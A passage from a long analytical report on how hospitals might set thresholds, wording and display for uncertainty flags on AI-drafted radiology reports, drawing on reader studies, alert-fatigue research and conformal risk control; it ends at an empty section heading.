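Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, more closely simulated a radiologist editing a draft. They created simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans by having GPT-4 insert the findings of each original report into a standard template, then planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. A radiologist and two trainees reported the scans, sometimes from the drafts and sometimes from an ordinary template that describes everything as normal.

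Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the drafts. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 without (about 11 in 29), a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, such small counts are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in errors to a 75% rise. Acosta and colleagues, several of whom work for the company a2z Radiology AI, rightly call for a larger trial.

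Even a larger trial of this kind would need to count how many of the planted errors survived in the signed reports. The researchers counted only the total number of significant errors. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts contained another radiologist's findings, which should have made the signed reports better. That benefit could easily hide a failure to catch the planted errors.

The display in this pilot also worked a little like a flag. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, and left normal statements unhighlighted. An invented effusion would therefore be highlighted, while a missed one would appear as "No pleural effusion" in plain text. If radiologists assume that plain text is correct, they should correct more of the invented findings than the missed ones. Acosta and colleagues did not report that comparison, and 20 scans would have been too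 few to settle it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often primary care doctors missed errors in another kind of draft, AI-written replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of these faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Radiologists may well miss a smaller share because they can check a draft against the image.

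A draft can also lead a radiologist to leave out a finding they would otherwise have reported. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes a case in which the draft mentioned scattered calcifications in the lungs. Four of five radiologists put the calcifications in their reports, and only one kept a nodule. Whichever description was right, the draft changed what most of them wrote. In the same study, drafts improved detection of other problems. For example, sensitivity for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs rose from 77.7% to 87.4%.

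### Where radiologists look when the report is already filled in

If drafts lead radiologists to examine less of the image, eye tracking should show it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight trainee radiologists and medical students report the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways. The participants first typed free text, then filled in a template of listed findings, and finally edited a template that an AI model had filled in. The study used an expert panel's majority verdict as the correct answer.

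| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gaze on the image, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Gaze on the image, experienced trainees | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

With the AI-filled template, novices looked at the image for less than a third as long as with free text, yet agreed with the experts more often. More experienced trainees looked for about the same time in every mode. But the researchers measured accuracy only on the findings the template listed, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. With either template, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs, which the template did not cover. In the earlier example of the 70-year-old man, the small nodule was near the top of the left lung.

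The template itself probably caused much of this narrowing, since none of the gaze measures differed significantly between the empty and AI-filled versions. The sessions also ran in a fixed order with the same X-rays each time, which may have contributed. The readers did not follow the AI blindly. The model scored 0.81 on its own, higher than the readers scored with its help, so they must have changed some of its correct entries. The researchers had told them that the model was a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

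A narrower gaze is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas of mammograms and less on the rest of the breast, and found cancers more accurately. By contrast, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot with chest X-rays, found that AI marks made readings longer and the search wider. Viewing time is therefore a poor substitute for counting missed findings, especially those the AI also missed.

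### Learning or complacency

Radiologists may rely on AI drafts more as they get used to them. Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham and colleagues had five radiologists work through AI drafts on 756 chest X-rays. Over the experiment, the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and the average time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

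The faster reading could be good news if the radiologists had learned which parts of a draft they could trust, or had stopped rewriting sentences that were correct but not in their own style. But they may also have been checking less carefully, and we can't tell which from reading speed alone.

The overall acceptance rate cannot distinguish them. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 drafts are sound and 400 need a correction. These counts are invented, but they match the rates Hong and colleagues observed.

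| | Sound drafts accepted | Faulty drafts accepted | All drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 480 of 600 | 66 of 400 | 54.6% |
| At the end, if radiologists learned | 536 of 600 | 66 of 400 | 60.2% |
| At the end, if they became complacent | 480 of 600 | 122 of 400 | 60.2% |

If the radiologists became complacent, they would let through nearly twice as many faulty drafts, with no visible change in the overall rate.

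Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) says that the radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts on normal X-rays and 52.6% on abnormal ones, so they were not simply approving everything. These rates are only a loose guide to whether the radiologists were catching errors, because a draft can be right or wrong on either kind of X-ray. Hong and colleagues say that greater comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies in clinical settings.

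In daily use, acceptance may also rise because the drafts have improved. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York who could use AI drafts to answer patients' messages. Their use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the developers refined the prompts. A hospital that sees acceptance rise after a software update would have to rule out better drafts before attributing the rise to a change in its radiologists' behavior.

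The most useful data would be separate acceptance rates for sound and faulty drafts, measured early and late in a radiologist's use of the system. Researchers could measure these by planting errors of similar difficulty at intervals in a simulated worklist, with the cases in random order. In a working hospital, where nobody should plant errors in real reports, independent radiologists could re-read a sample of accepted drafts, including unflagged ones. Counting later corrections to signed reports, as the Northwestern study did, is easier but misses any error that nobody notices.

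### What an unmarked sentence may come to mean

Radiologists may assume that the software has checked and cleared an unflagged sentence. The Nottingham readers seem to have treated unmarked tissue this way. The mistake would be even easier to make with a draft because, unlike an unmarked area of a mammogram, an unflagged sentence states a finding, or the absence of one, in words that the radiologist can sign without changing.

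This could cancel out much of a flag's benefit. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 drafts contained a significant error, and the flag marked 70 of those. Suppose that radiologists catch 71% of errors without flags, and that adding flags lowers this to 39% for the 30 unmarked errors, as in Nottingham. They would miss 29 errors without flags. With flags they would miss about 18 of the unmarked errors, so they would have to catch 85% of the flagged ones to keep the total at 29. Borrowing figures from mammography is crude, and a radiologist who already distrusts the drafts may relax much less. But a study of flagged sentences alone would not detect this loss.

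Imperfect assistance can still do more good than harm. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a large randomised trial of mammography screening. AI-supported screening found 244 cancers, against 203 with standard double reading, without increasing false positives. Readers looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, and two radiologists read each of the highest-risk cases. Some readers may still have missed cancers because the software didn't mark them, but the extra cancers found outnumbered any missed this way.

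Nobody appears to have tested directly whether uncertainty flags make radiologists less careful with the rest of a draft. A suitable experiment would give radiologists the same drafts with and without flags, in random order. Some errors would be in sentences that never carried a flag, and others would be omitted findings. The experiment would mainly compare how many of those errors the radiologists corrected in each condition, and it would have to run long enough for them to get used to the flags.

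## Choosing the threshold for a flag

A hospital turns a confidence score into a flag by picking a threshold and flagging every draft that scores below it. A higher threshold flags more drafts. The better choice depends on how common errors are, how much harm they do, and how radiologists respond to the flags. The radiologists' response is the hardest of these to predict, and it can change whether a high or low threshold is better.

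### Two flags from one score

A flag's PPV depends on the error rate as well as on its sensitivity and specificity:

PPV = (sensitivity × error rate) / [sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)]

The numerator is the share of all drafts that are both wrong and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are correct but flagged.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* provides a real case for checking the formula. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. The formula gives a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one, which matches the PPV reported in the paper.

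Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a clinically significant error. A hospital can set a loose threshold (flag A) or a strict one (flag B) on the same score.

| | Flag A (loose) | Flag B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Correct drafts flagged | 285 | about 48 |
| All drafts flagged | 325 | about 73 |
| PPV | 12% | 34% |
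| Errors left unflagged | 10 | 25 |

These invented figures are optimistic. A score would need an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more to produce both flags, whereas ConRad's was between 0.61 and 0.64 against human raters.

Loosening the threshold from B to A adds about 252 flags, and only 15 of those (6%) mark an error, barely more than the 5% expected from picking drafts at random. A's overall PPV is higher, at 12%, because it includes the flags already raised at B, which are more often correct.

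### What the radiologist does with each flag

A flag only helps if someone corrects the error. Let q be the chance that the radiologist corrects an error in a flagged draft, and u the chance that they correct one in an unflagged draft. Then:

errors caught = q × flagged errors + u × unflagged errors

The values of q and u below are assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on them. They allow for clinicians taking somewhat less care with unflagged drafts, and for a weaker response to flag A because only one in eight of its flags is correct.

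| | q | u | Errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | 0.5 | 25 |
| Flag A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28 |
| Flag B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 32.5 |
| Flag A, if radiologists respond as well as they do to B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Flag B, if radiologists barely check unflagged drafts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 25 |

Flag B does better in the second and third rows even though it marks far fewer errors. Loosening the threshold flags 15 more errors and raises the radiologist's chance of catching each of them from 0.4 to 0.6, an expected gain of three caught errors. But it also lowers the chance of catching each of the 25 errors that B already flagged from 0.9 to 0.6, an expected loss of 7.5.

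If radiologists kept responding to A as they do to B, A would be clearly better. The two flags perform equally well when q for A is about 0.71. The choice therefore depends on how fast q falls as PPV falls, which can't be determined from any published figure for radiology drafts.

The other danger, shown in the last row, is that u falls to 0.1 and B does no better than having no flags. A drop that large would be extreme, but the assumed fall from 0.5 to 0.4 may be too small, since sensitivity in the Nottingham study fell from 71% to 39% when the AI was silent. The same proportional fall would put u at about 0.27, where B would catch about 29 errors and A about 27.

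Strict probability matching would be even worse. Suppose radiologists recheck 12% of A's flagged drafts and 34% of B's, catch 90% of the errors in those, and read the other flagged drafts as if they had no flag. With u at 0.4, they would catch about 22 errors with A and 24 with B, and the hospital would do better without flags.

### Measuring the response

Engineers have known for decades that tuning an alarm on its own can give the wrong setting. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated alarm and its human operator as a single detection system. They found that the best threshold for the whole system was not the one designers usually chose, which gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. They also found that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

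For flags, that means measuring q and u, which a hospital could do by running a simulated worklist with planted errors at two or more thresholds. With 40 flagged errors, an estimate of 0.6 for q has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the range includes the tie at 0.71. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 takes about 370 flagged errors.

Testing every threshold may not be necessary. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. They measured how often people were right at each probability, then used those rates to predict accuracy under five policies for sharing the AI's estimate or letting the AI decide. When they tested the policies, every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

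People in the experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, though the effect on their accuracy was small. A three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability. If that holds for radiologists, a hospital loses little by using one or two thresholds instead of showing every score.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping information. In the fact-checking experiment, human and AI judgments were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20). A radiologist and a drafting model look at the same image, so their judgments may be much more correlated. A hospital should therefore still test its chosen threshold directly.

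One small study provides weak but discouraging evidence about q and u. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that flags doubtful sentences in AI-written medical summaries and points out important material that the summary omits. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. The software raised the share of omissions brought to their attention from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. But the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates.

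If q and u were equal, the hallucination flags did not help, however accurate they were. The study was too small to establish that q and u were equal. Clinicians also had to look for missing content as well as edit the summary, which may have drawn their attention away from the hallucinations.

### When a flag is worth a check

A hospital can also work out a threshold from costs. Flagging a draft changes the chance of catching an error in it from u to q. If the draft has a probability p of containing an error, and a missed error does harm H, then the flag prevents an average harm of p × H × (q − u). If checking the draft costs c in time and attention, the flag is worthwhile when:

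p × H × (q − u) > c

Dividing through gives the threshold: flag the draft when p is greater than c / [H × (q − u)].

Suppose a missed error is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check. If q is 0.9 and u is 0.4, a draft is worth flagging when its chance of error is above 1 / (100 × (0.9 − 0.4)), or 2%. If q falls to 0.6, the threshold rises to 5%. Fewer flags are worth showing when radiologists respond to them less, and none are when q equals u.

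The rule needs p to be a true probability, so a hospital would first have to work out how often drafts with each confidence score contain a significant error.

Treating q as fixed overlooks some of the harm done by poor flags, because they also weaken the response to other flags. The extra flags that A adds are right 6% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold at A's own q, so each looks worth showing on its own. But adding them cuts the number of errors caught from 32.5 to 28, because clinicians respond less to the flags that were already there.

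Comparing whole thresholds is safer. At the same 100-to-1 ratio, A's three extra catches compared with no flags are worth 300 checks, but its 325 flags could require up to 325 checks. B's 7.5 extra catches are worth 750 checks and require about 73.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) supports weighing importance along with uncertainty when choosing which aspects of an AI's assessment to send to a human expert. In its model, the value of asking about an aspect depends on how much it matters to the final decision and how uncertain the expert's answer remains once the AI's is known. In a test on existing reviews, consulting humans on three well-chosen aspects out of ten predicted the outcome as well as consulting them on all ten.

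### Separate thresholds by severity

The rule includes H, so a single threshold for every kind of error makes little sense. The harms below are invented, and q − u is set to 0.5.

| Error in the draft | Harm, in unnecessary checks | Flag if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Says "no pneumothorax" when there is one | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Puts pneumonia in the wrong lung | 100 | 2% |
| Misdescribes minor wear in the spine | 5 | 40% |

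The system should rarely flag a doubtful sentence about spinal wear, but it should flag a statement that there is no pneumothorax even when that statement is very likely correct.

A threshold of 0.2% can be too low. If the model wrongly denies a pneumothorax in more than 0.2% of drafts, the average draft is already over the threshold, and the software might flag nearly every report. Radiologists then couldn't use the flag to decide which reports to check. It would be better for them to look for a pneumothorax on every chest X-ray, flagged or not, and for the software to flag only the reports with the highest scores.

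A hospital also can't set thresholds by severity if its error measure ignores severity. Kontogeorgis and colleagues note that CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each. A developer who tunes a flag against CheXbert will treat the two errors alike.

Hospitals already use separate thresholds for other kinds of alerts. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes green alerts for patients who may soon go home and red alerts for those at high risk of dying. The developers chose each threshold from its own trade-off between PPV and sensitivity. They loosened the green threshold until the alerts caught 75% of upcoming discharges, with a PPV of 62%. A red alert appears when the predicted risk of death is high or has changed sharply since the day before.

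The drawback is that each threshold needs its own data. In a few months, a hospital may collect hundreds of errors but only a handful in which the draft wrongly ruled out a pneumothorax, too few to tell whether a threshold of 0.2% or 0.5% is better.

### Fewer misses or fewer flags

People who would minimise misses argue that a missed pneumothorax can kill, while a false flag wastes only seconds. Designers of alarms in safety-critical workplaces have mostly taken this view, setting thresholds so low that the slightest deviation sounds an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Missed events can also destroy trust in a warning system. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation at the La Soufrière volcano, which people later judged justified although no eruption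 followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn of the Nevado del Ruiz eruption.

A loose threshold also leaves fewer errors exposed to careless reading. For each drop of 0.1 in u, clinicians catch one fewer error with flag A and 2.5 fewer with flag B.

The argument for protecting attention is that people respond less after weeks of false alarms, so the fail-safe setting is no longer safe. False marks also take time even when readers correctly dismiss them. In the Nottingham mammography study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

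The Nottingham researchers advise vendors to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers without adding marks. They prioritise missed cancers because readers may dismiss false marks. Vendors cannot achieve both aims by moving the threshold on an existing score. They need a better score to catch more errors with the same number of flags.

One way to protect clinicians' attention is to cap the number of flags. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that clinicians agree an alert budget before developers train the model. In their example, software scores every patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert and the PPV is 20%, staff get six alerts a day, of which about five are useless. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7% and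 the PPV must be at least 33%. Developers then look for the highest sensitivity within those limits.

A cap on the flag rate also limits sensitivity, as rearranging the definitions shows:

sensitivity = PPV × flag rate / error rate

If 5% of drafts contain a significant error and the hospital allows flags on only 3%, even a perfect flag can mark at most 60% of those drafts. A 10% cap would allow flag B, which marks about 7% of drafts, and rule out flag A. It would also rule out a cut-off of 8 on ConRad's sentence scores, which would mark two thirds of all sentences.

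According to *P-WIN deployment*, the developers of P-WIN, a warning system for children's intensive care, first chose a threshold that had caught 80% of emergencies in earlier data. They then reduced the number of alerts by silencing further ones for 12 hours after each alert. Silencing helps much less with flags, because they seldom repeat. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* plots the number of alerts per patient per day against the share of emergencies preceded by an alert, at every threshold. A hospital should ask for this graph before choosing a threshold for flags.

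With current uncertainty scores, a strict threshold that protects radiologists' attention seems better justified for most errors, because loosening it mainly adds flags that are little better than random. A looser threshold is easier to justify for the few findings where a miss could be fatal, provided that radiologists can tell those flags from the rest.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal risk control lets a hospital set a limit on misses and derive the threshold from it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it from conformal prediction. To use it on drafts, the hospital first collects a calibration set of n drafts whose errors are known. It then decides what counts as a failure, such as a draft that has a significant error and no flag, and sets the highest failure rate it will accept, α. Finally, it chooses the strictest threshold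 for which:

(failures in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next draft is a failure. (The general formula also handles failures of different sizes.)

Suppose the hospital calibrates on the 1,000 drafts in the example and accepts unflagged errors in 2% of drafts. The threshold may leave up to 19 errors unflagged, because 20/1,001 is just under 2%. Flag B leaves 25, so it flags too few drafts. Flag A leaves ten, so it flags more drafts than necessary. The method would choose a threshold between them that flags at least 31 of the 50 errors. With fewer than 49 calibration drafts, no threshold could meet the target, and the software would have to flag every draft.

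The next draft is guaranteed to have at most a 2% chance, on average, of containing an unflagged significant error. This guarantee holds however poor the score is, but with a poor score the hospital must flag more drafts. If the score ranked drafts at random, the hospital would have to flag about 62% of them to include 31 of the 50 errors.

Bedi and colleagues used this method for CARE's hallucination flags. They allowed at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged hallucination, and the average failure rate stayed within that limit on all five kinds of document they tested. The flags marked 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of hallucinations. Ordinary thresholds chosen for the best F1 score, a common summary of PPV and sensitivity, exceeded the limit in 22 of 30 tests across hallucinations and omissions.

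For summaries of chest X-ray findings, CARE flagged 24% of sentences and caught 83% of hallucinations. Since 6.6% of sentences were hallucinated, that implies a PPV of about 22%. This result would be respectable for flags on a draft report, which has to be checked against an image. CARE's task was easier because it compared each summary sentence with the source text.

The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. Conformal risk control needs a measure of failure that never rises as the software adds flags. Misses meet this requirement, but PPV doesn't, because an extra flag can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, the basic method can fail by almost any amount.

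Two newer papers relax this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that stability is enough, where stability roughly means that removing one calibration case hardly changes the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the failure rate can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of thresholds considered and n is the number of calibration drafts. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 drafts, that is about 0.07. A hospital aiming for a PPV of 34% would probably want a smaller margin.

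The guarantee also holds only on average. If 100 of the 1,000 drafts are for intensive care patients, failures could occur in 11% of those and 1% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 2%. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this if each group has enough drafts. Alijani and colleagues similarly give a separate guarantee for each part of a brain tumour, but they do not guarantee that all of the ranges will be right at once.

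The guarantee also depends on the labels used for calibration. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label errors, then checked a few documents against two clinicians' labels. The software failed to flag 6.7% of the omissions in summaries of doctor–patient conversations according to one clinician's labels, and 21%, which is over the limit, according to the other's. Because radiologists disagree so much, a limit that holds for the errors one radiologist labels may not hold for those another labels.

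Changing the product after calibration can also break the guarantee without anyone noticing. CARE flags an omission only if the missing sentence seems both important and absent from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance test alone and then added the absence test, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit. Capping the number of flags per report after calibration could also push misses over the limit, so the hospital should calibrate with the cap in place.

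A hospital might prefer to limit the error rate among unflagged drafts, since radiologists may come to trust those drafts. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides a method for this and uses radiology reports as an example. Flag A leaves 675 drafts unflagged, of which 10 (1.5%) are wrong. Flag B leaves about 927 unflagged, of which 25 (2.7%) are wrong. This rate is more useful to radiologists than sensitivity because it is the chance that an unflagged draft is wrong.

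None of these methods accounts for what radiologists do after a flag appears. A threshold can keep unflagged errors within the limit, but if radiologists ignore the flags, q is low and many flagged errors end up in signed reports.

### When to reset the threshold

A threshold that works well can stop doing so even if nobody changes it. Suppose a new drafting model cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, and flag B keeps its sensitivity and specificity. The flag then marks 59 drafts per 1,000 instead of 73, and its PPV falls from 34% to 17%. Radiologists now have to check twice as many flags to find one error, but the flag rate changes too little to give much warning of this.

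A change in patients can raise the number of alerts even when the threshold stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed a widely used sepsis alert with a fixed threshold through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

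Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many may have been, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the alerts created extra work either way. A winter surge of pneumonia or a new contract to read intensive care X-rays could similarly increase the number of flags on draft reports and the work they create.

The conformal guarantee also lapses in these situations, because it assumes that new drafts resemble the calibration set. Bedi and colleagues found that their thresholds transferred less reliably to other kinds of document without recalibration. A hospital should recalibrate on its own recent drafts before switching on a new drafting model, and whenever its mix of patients changes substantially. Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest agreeing in advance which changes will trigger this. They would suspend alerts if scores shift across the whole unit without a matching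 change in how often patients deteriorate. For flags, the equivalent sign would be a shift in confidence scores with no change in how often radiologists find significant errors.

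## How a flag is worded, placed and timed

Once a threshold settles which drafts and sentences get a flag, the hospital still has to decide how to word the flag, where to put it and when to show it. Researchers have tested most of these choices on people, but usually with skin photographs, mammograms or drug alerts. For draft reports, the results are a better guide to what to avoid than to what works best.

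### One sentence or the whole draft

A radiologist can check a flagged sentence in a few seconds, whereas a flag on a whole draft means rereading every sentence. But errors are much rarer per sentence than per report, so a sentence flag needs a much better score to reach the same PPV. On MAIRA-X's drafts, a flag placed at random would be right about one time in five on reports and one time in 38 on sentences.

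Sentence flags also can't mark what the draft leaves out. A reasonable compromise is to mark doubtful sentences and list possible omissions on a separate line below the draft. The closest thing to a trial of this is the CARE study, which tested both kinds of prompt on AI-written medical summaries. The omission prompts helped, but the marks on doubtful sentences made little difference.

Each flag should cover one finding. Radiologists often write "No pneumothorax or effusion", and if that whole sentence is flagged, the reader can't tell which of the two findings is in doubt.

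Microsoft's design guidance page *Uncertainty highlighting* describes highlighting individual words to which the model gave a low probability. In a radiology draft, this would often highlight words only because they have close synonyms. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

### Numbers, labels and frequencies

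In the most direct test of wording, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 people without medical training judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin lesions showed cancer. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right in 12 cases. Each participant saw the AI's confidence in one of four forms. The last column shows how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer when it was wrong.

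| Display | Example | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | – | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 82 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 72 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign | 12 of 21 (57%) |

People were more likely to switch when the AI's confidence was higher, but only when that confidence was worded as a frequency. With either percentage wording, there was no detectable relation between the AI's confidence and switching. This is decent evidence that people use frequencies and ignore bare percentages.

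The frequency wording did not protect anyone from wrong advice, though, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The AI's three mistakes had raw confidences of 94%, 82% and 64%, so in two of the three cases, reading the display accurately would have encouraged people to switch.

The wording may also have exaggerated the AI's doubts. The software multiplied the confidence by itself to get the second number, so 72% confidence gave 72 and 51 (72% of 72, rounded down). At 90% confidence the display would show 90 and 81, and at 60%, 60 and 36. The second number therefore varies more than the percentage does, which could explain part of its effect. About a dozen people saw each display, most of them young and well educated, so the result needs repeating with radiologists.

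A flag can give a simple frequency, such as "3 in 10 such sentences needed correcting", which accounts for how common errors are, something people tend to overlook. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an online study with 46 participants, found that people relied on a diagnostic AI less appropriately when its training data were unbalanced between diseases. The AI's imbalance and people's tendency to ignore how common each disease was made each other worse.

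However, the hospital has to review enough flagged sentences to support the number. If it has reviewed only 40 and found 12 errors, "3 in 10" has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Graphical displays of uncertainty can fail even with people who know the task well. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital nurses and shift planners forecasts of how many staff a ward would need. Some versions had a shaded band around the forecast, which was wider on less certain days, and a button that explained the band. Nearly everyone could find the days that needed action, but they did badly when asked which days were most or least certain, with average scores between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

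The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. That might be a good thing if they had understood the bands, but many had not. When participants could also see how last month's forecasts had turned out, they found 75% of the most uncertain days instead of 44%, but they did no better on the other question about uncertainty. A frequency based on past corrections gives a radiologist the same kind of information in a few words.

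Labels are quicker to read than numbers, and in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability. But a label such as LOW, which Harrison.Rad 1.5 uses, is useful only once the hospital has counted how often text with that label is wrong. The same is true of colours, such as those in the traffic-light alerts used in Kenyan clinics.

Words like "possibly" are a worse choice for a flag because radiologists already use them to describe the patient. "Possible effusion: uncertain" could mean that the image is unclear or that the software may have generated a false finding. An instruction such as "check for fluid" avoids the ambiguity, and the frequency can follow it.

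### Three zones on a mammogram

The most impressive result for an uncertainty display comes from breast screening. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) conference in December 2026. Ordinary mammography software scores each case for suspicion of cancer but doesn't show how reliable the score is. The researchers' version sorted cases into three zones: "rule-in", where a positive prediction was reliable; "rule-out", where a negative prediction was reliable; and "uncertain", where the software advised radiologists to rely on their own reading.

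| | Unaided | Standard AI | Three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cases called normal that really are normal. Specificity, positive predictive value (PPV) and AUC (an overall measure of how well normal and abnormal cases are separated) did not differ significantly.

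The summary of Hall's article gives the sensitivity as 93%, but 95% fits the other figures better. For a fixed set of cases, specificity is proportional to:

(1 − sensitivity) × NPV / (1 − NPV)

This gives 0.76 for unaided reading. With the zones, it gives 0.88 if sensitivity was 95% and 1.23 if it was 93%. At 93%, specificity would be about 60% higher with the zones than without them, which is hard to reconcile with no significant difference. The calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they came from a single reader.

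Judging by the NPVs, the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers, so the gain could be much smaller in a clinic. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called normal came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, roughly five women in 1,000 have cancer, so calling every mammogram normal would give an NPV of 99.5%.

Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. The study was probably small, because a 33-percentage-point rise in sensitivity with no loss of specificity would normally raise the AUC too. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

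Still, the zones might work because they remove an ambiguity. When standard software leaves a mammogram unmarked, the reader can't tell whether it classified the tissue as normal with high confidence or couldn't classify it reliably. In the Nottingham study, readers missed many more cancers when the software marked nothing. An "uncertain" zone separates those two cases, so the reader knows when to search as if the software were absent.

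With present scores, hospitals should not add a rule-out zone to draft reports, such as a green mark on reliable sentences. Even among the few sentences to which ConRad gave its highest confidence, about a third had no support in the original reports. A green mark signals that clinicians can stop checking, so a hospital should not use one until it has measured the error rate among the sentences that would be marked and found it very low.

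In a smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and uncertainty score. Three classifications were correct, with low uncertainty. The other six were wrong, and the researchers chose them so that three had high uncertainty and three had misleadingly low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong classification in 12 of their 30 responses to these six images.

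This result is a reason not to expect much from a number beside the answer, but the study can't show whether the scores reduced agreement with wrong answers, increased it or made no difference. It made no comparison with experts who saw no score. Half of the wrong answers also came with a misleadingly reassuring score, and the paper does not report how the 12 responses divided between high and low uncertainty.

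### Silent marks and interruptions

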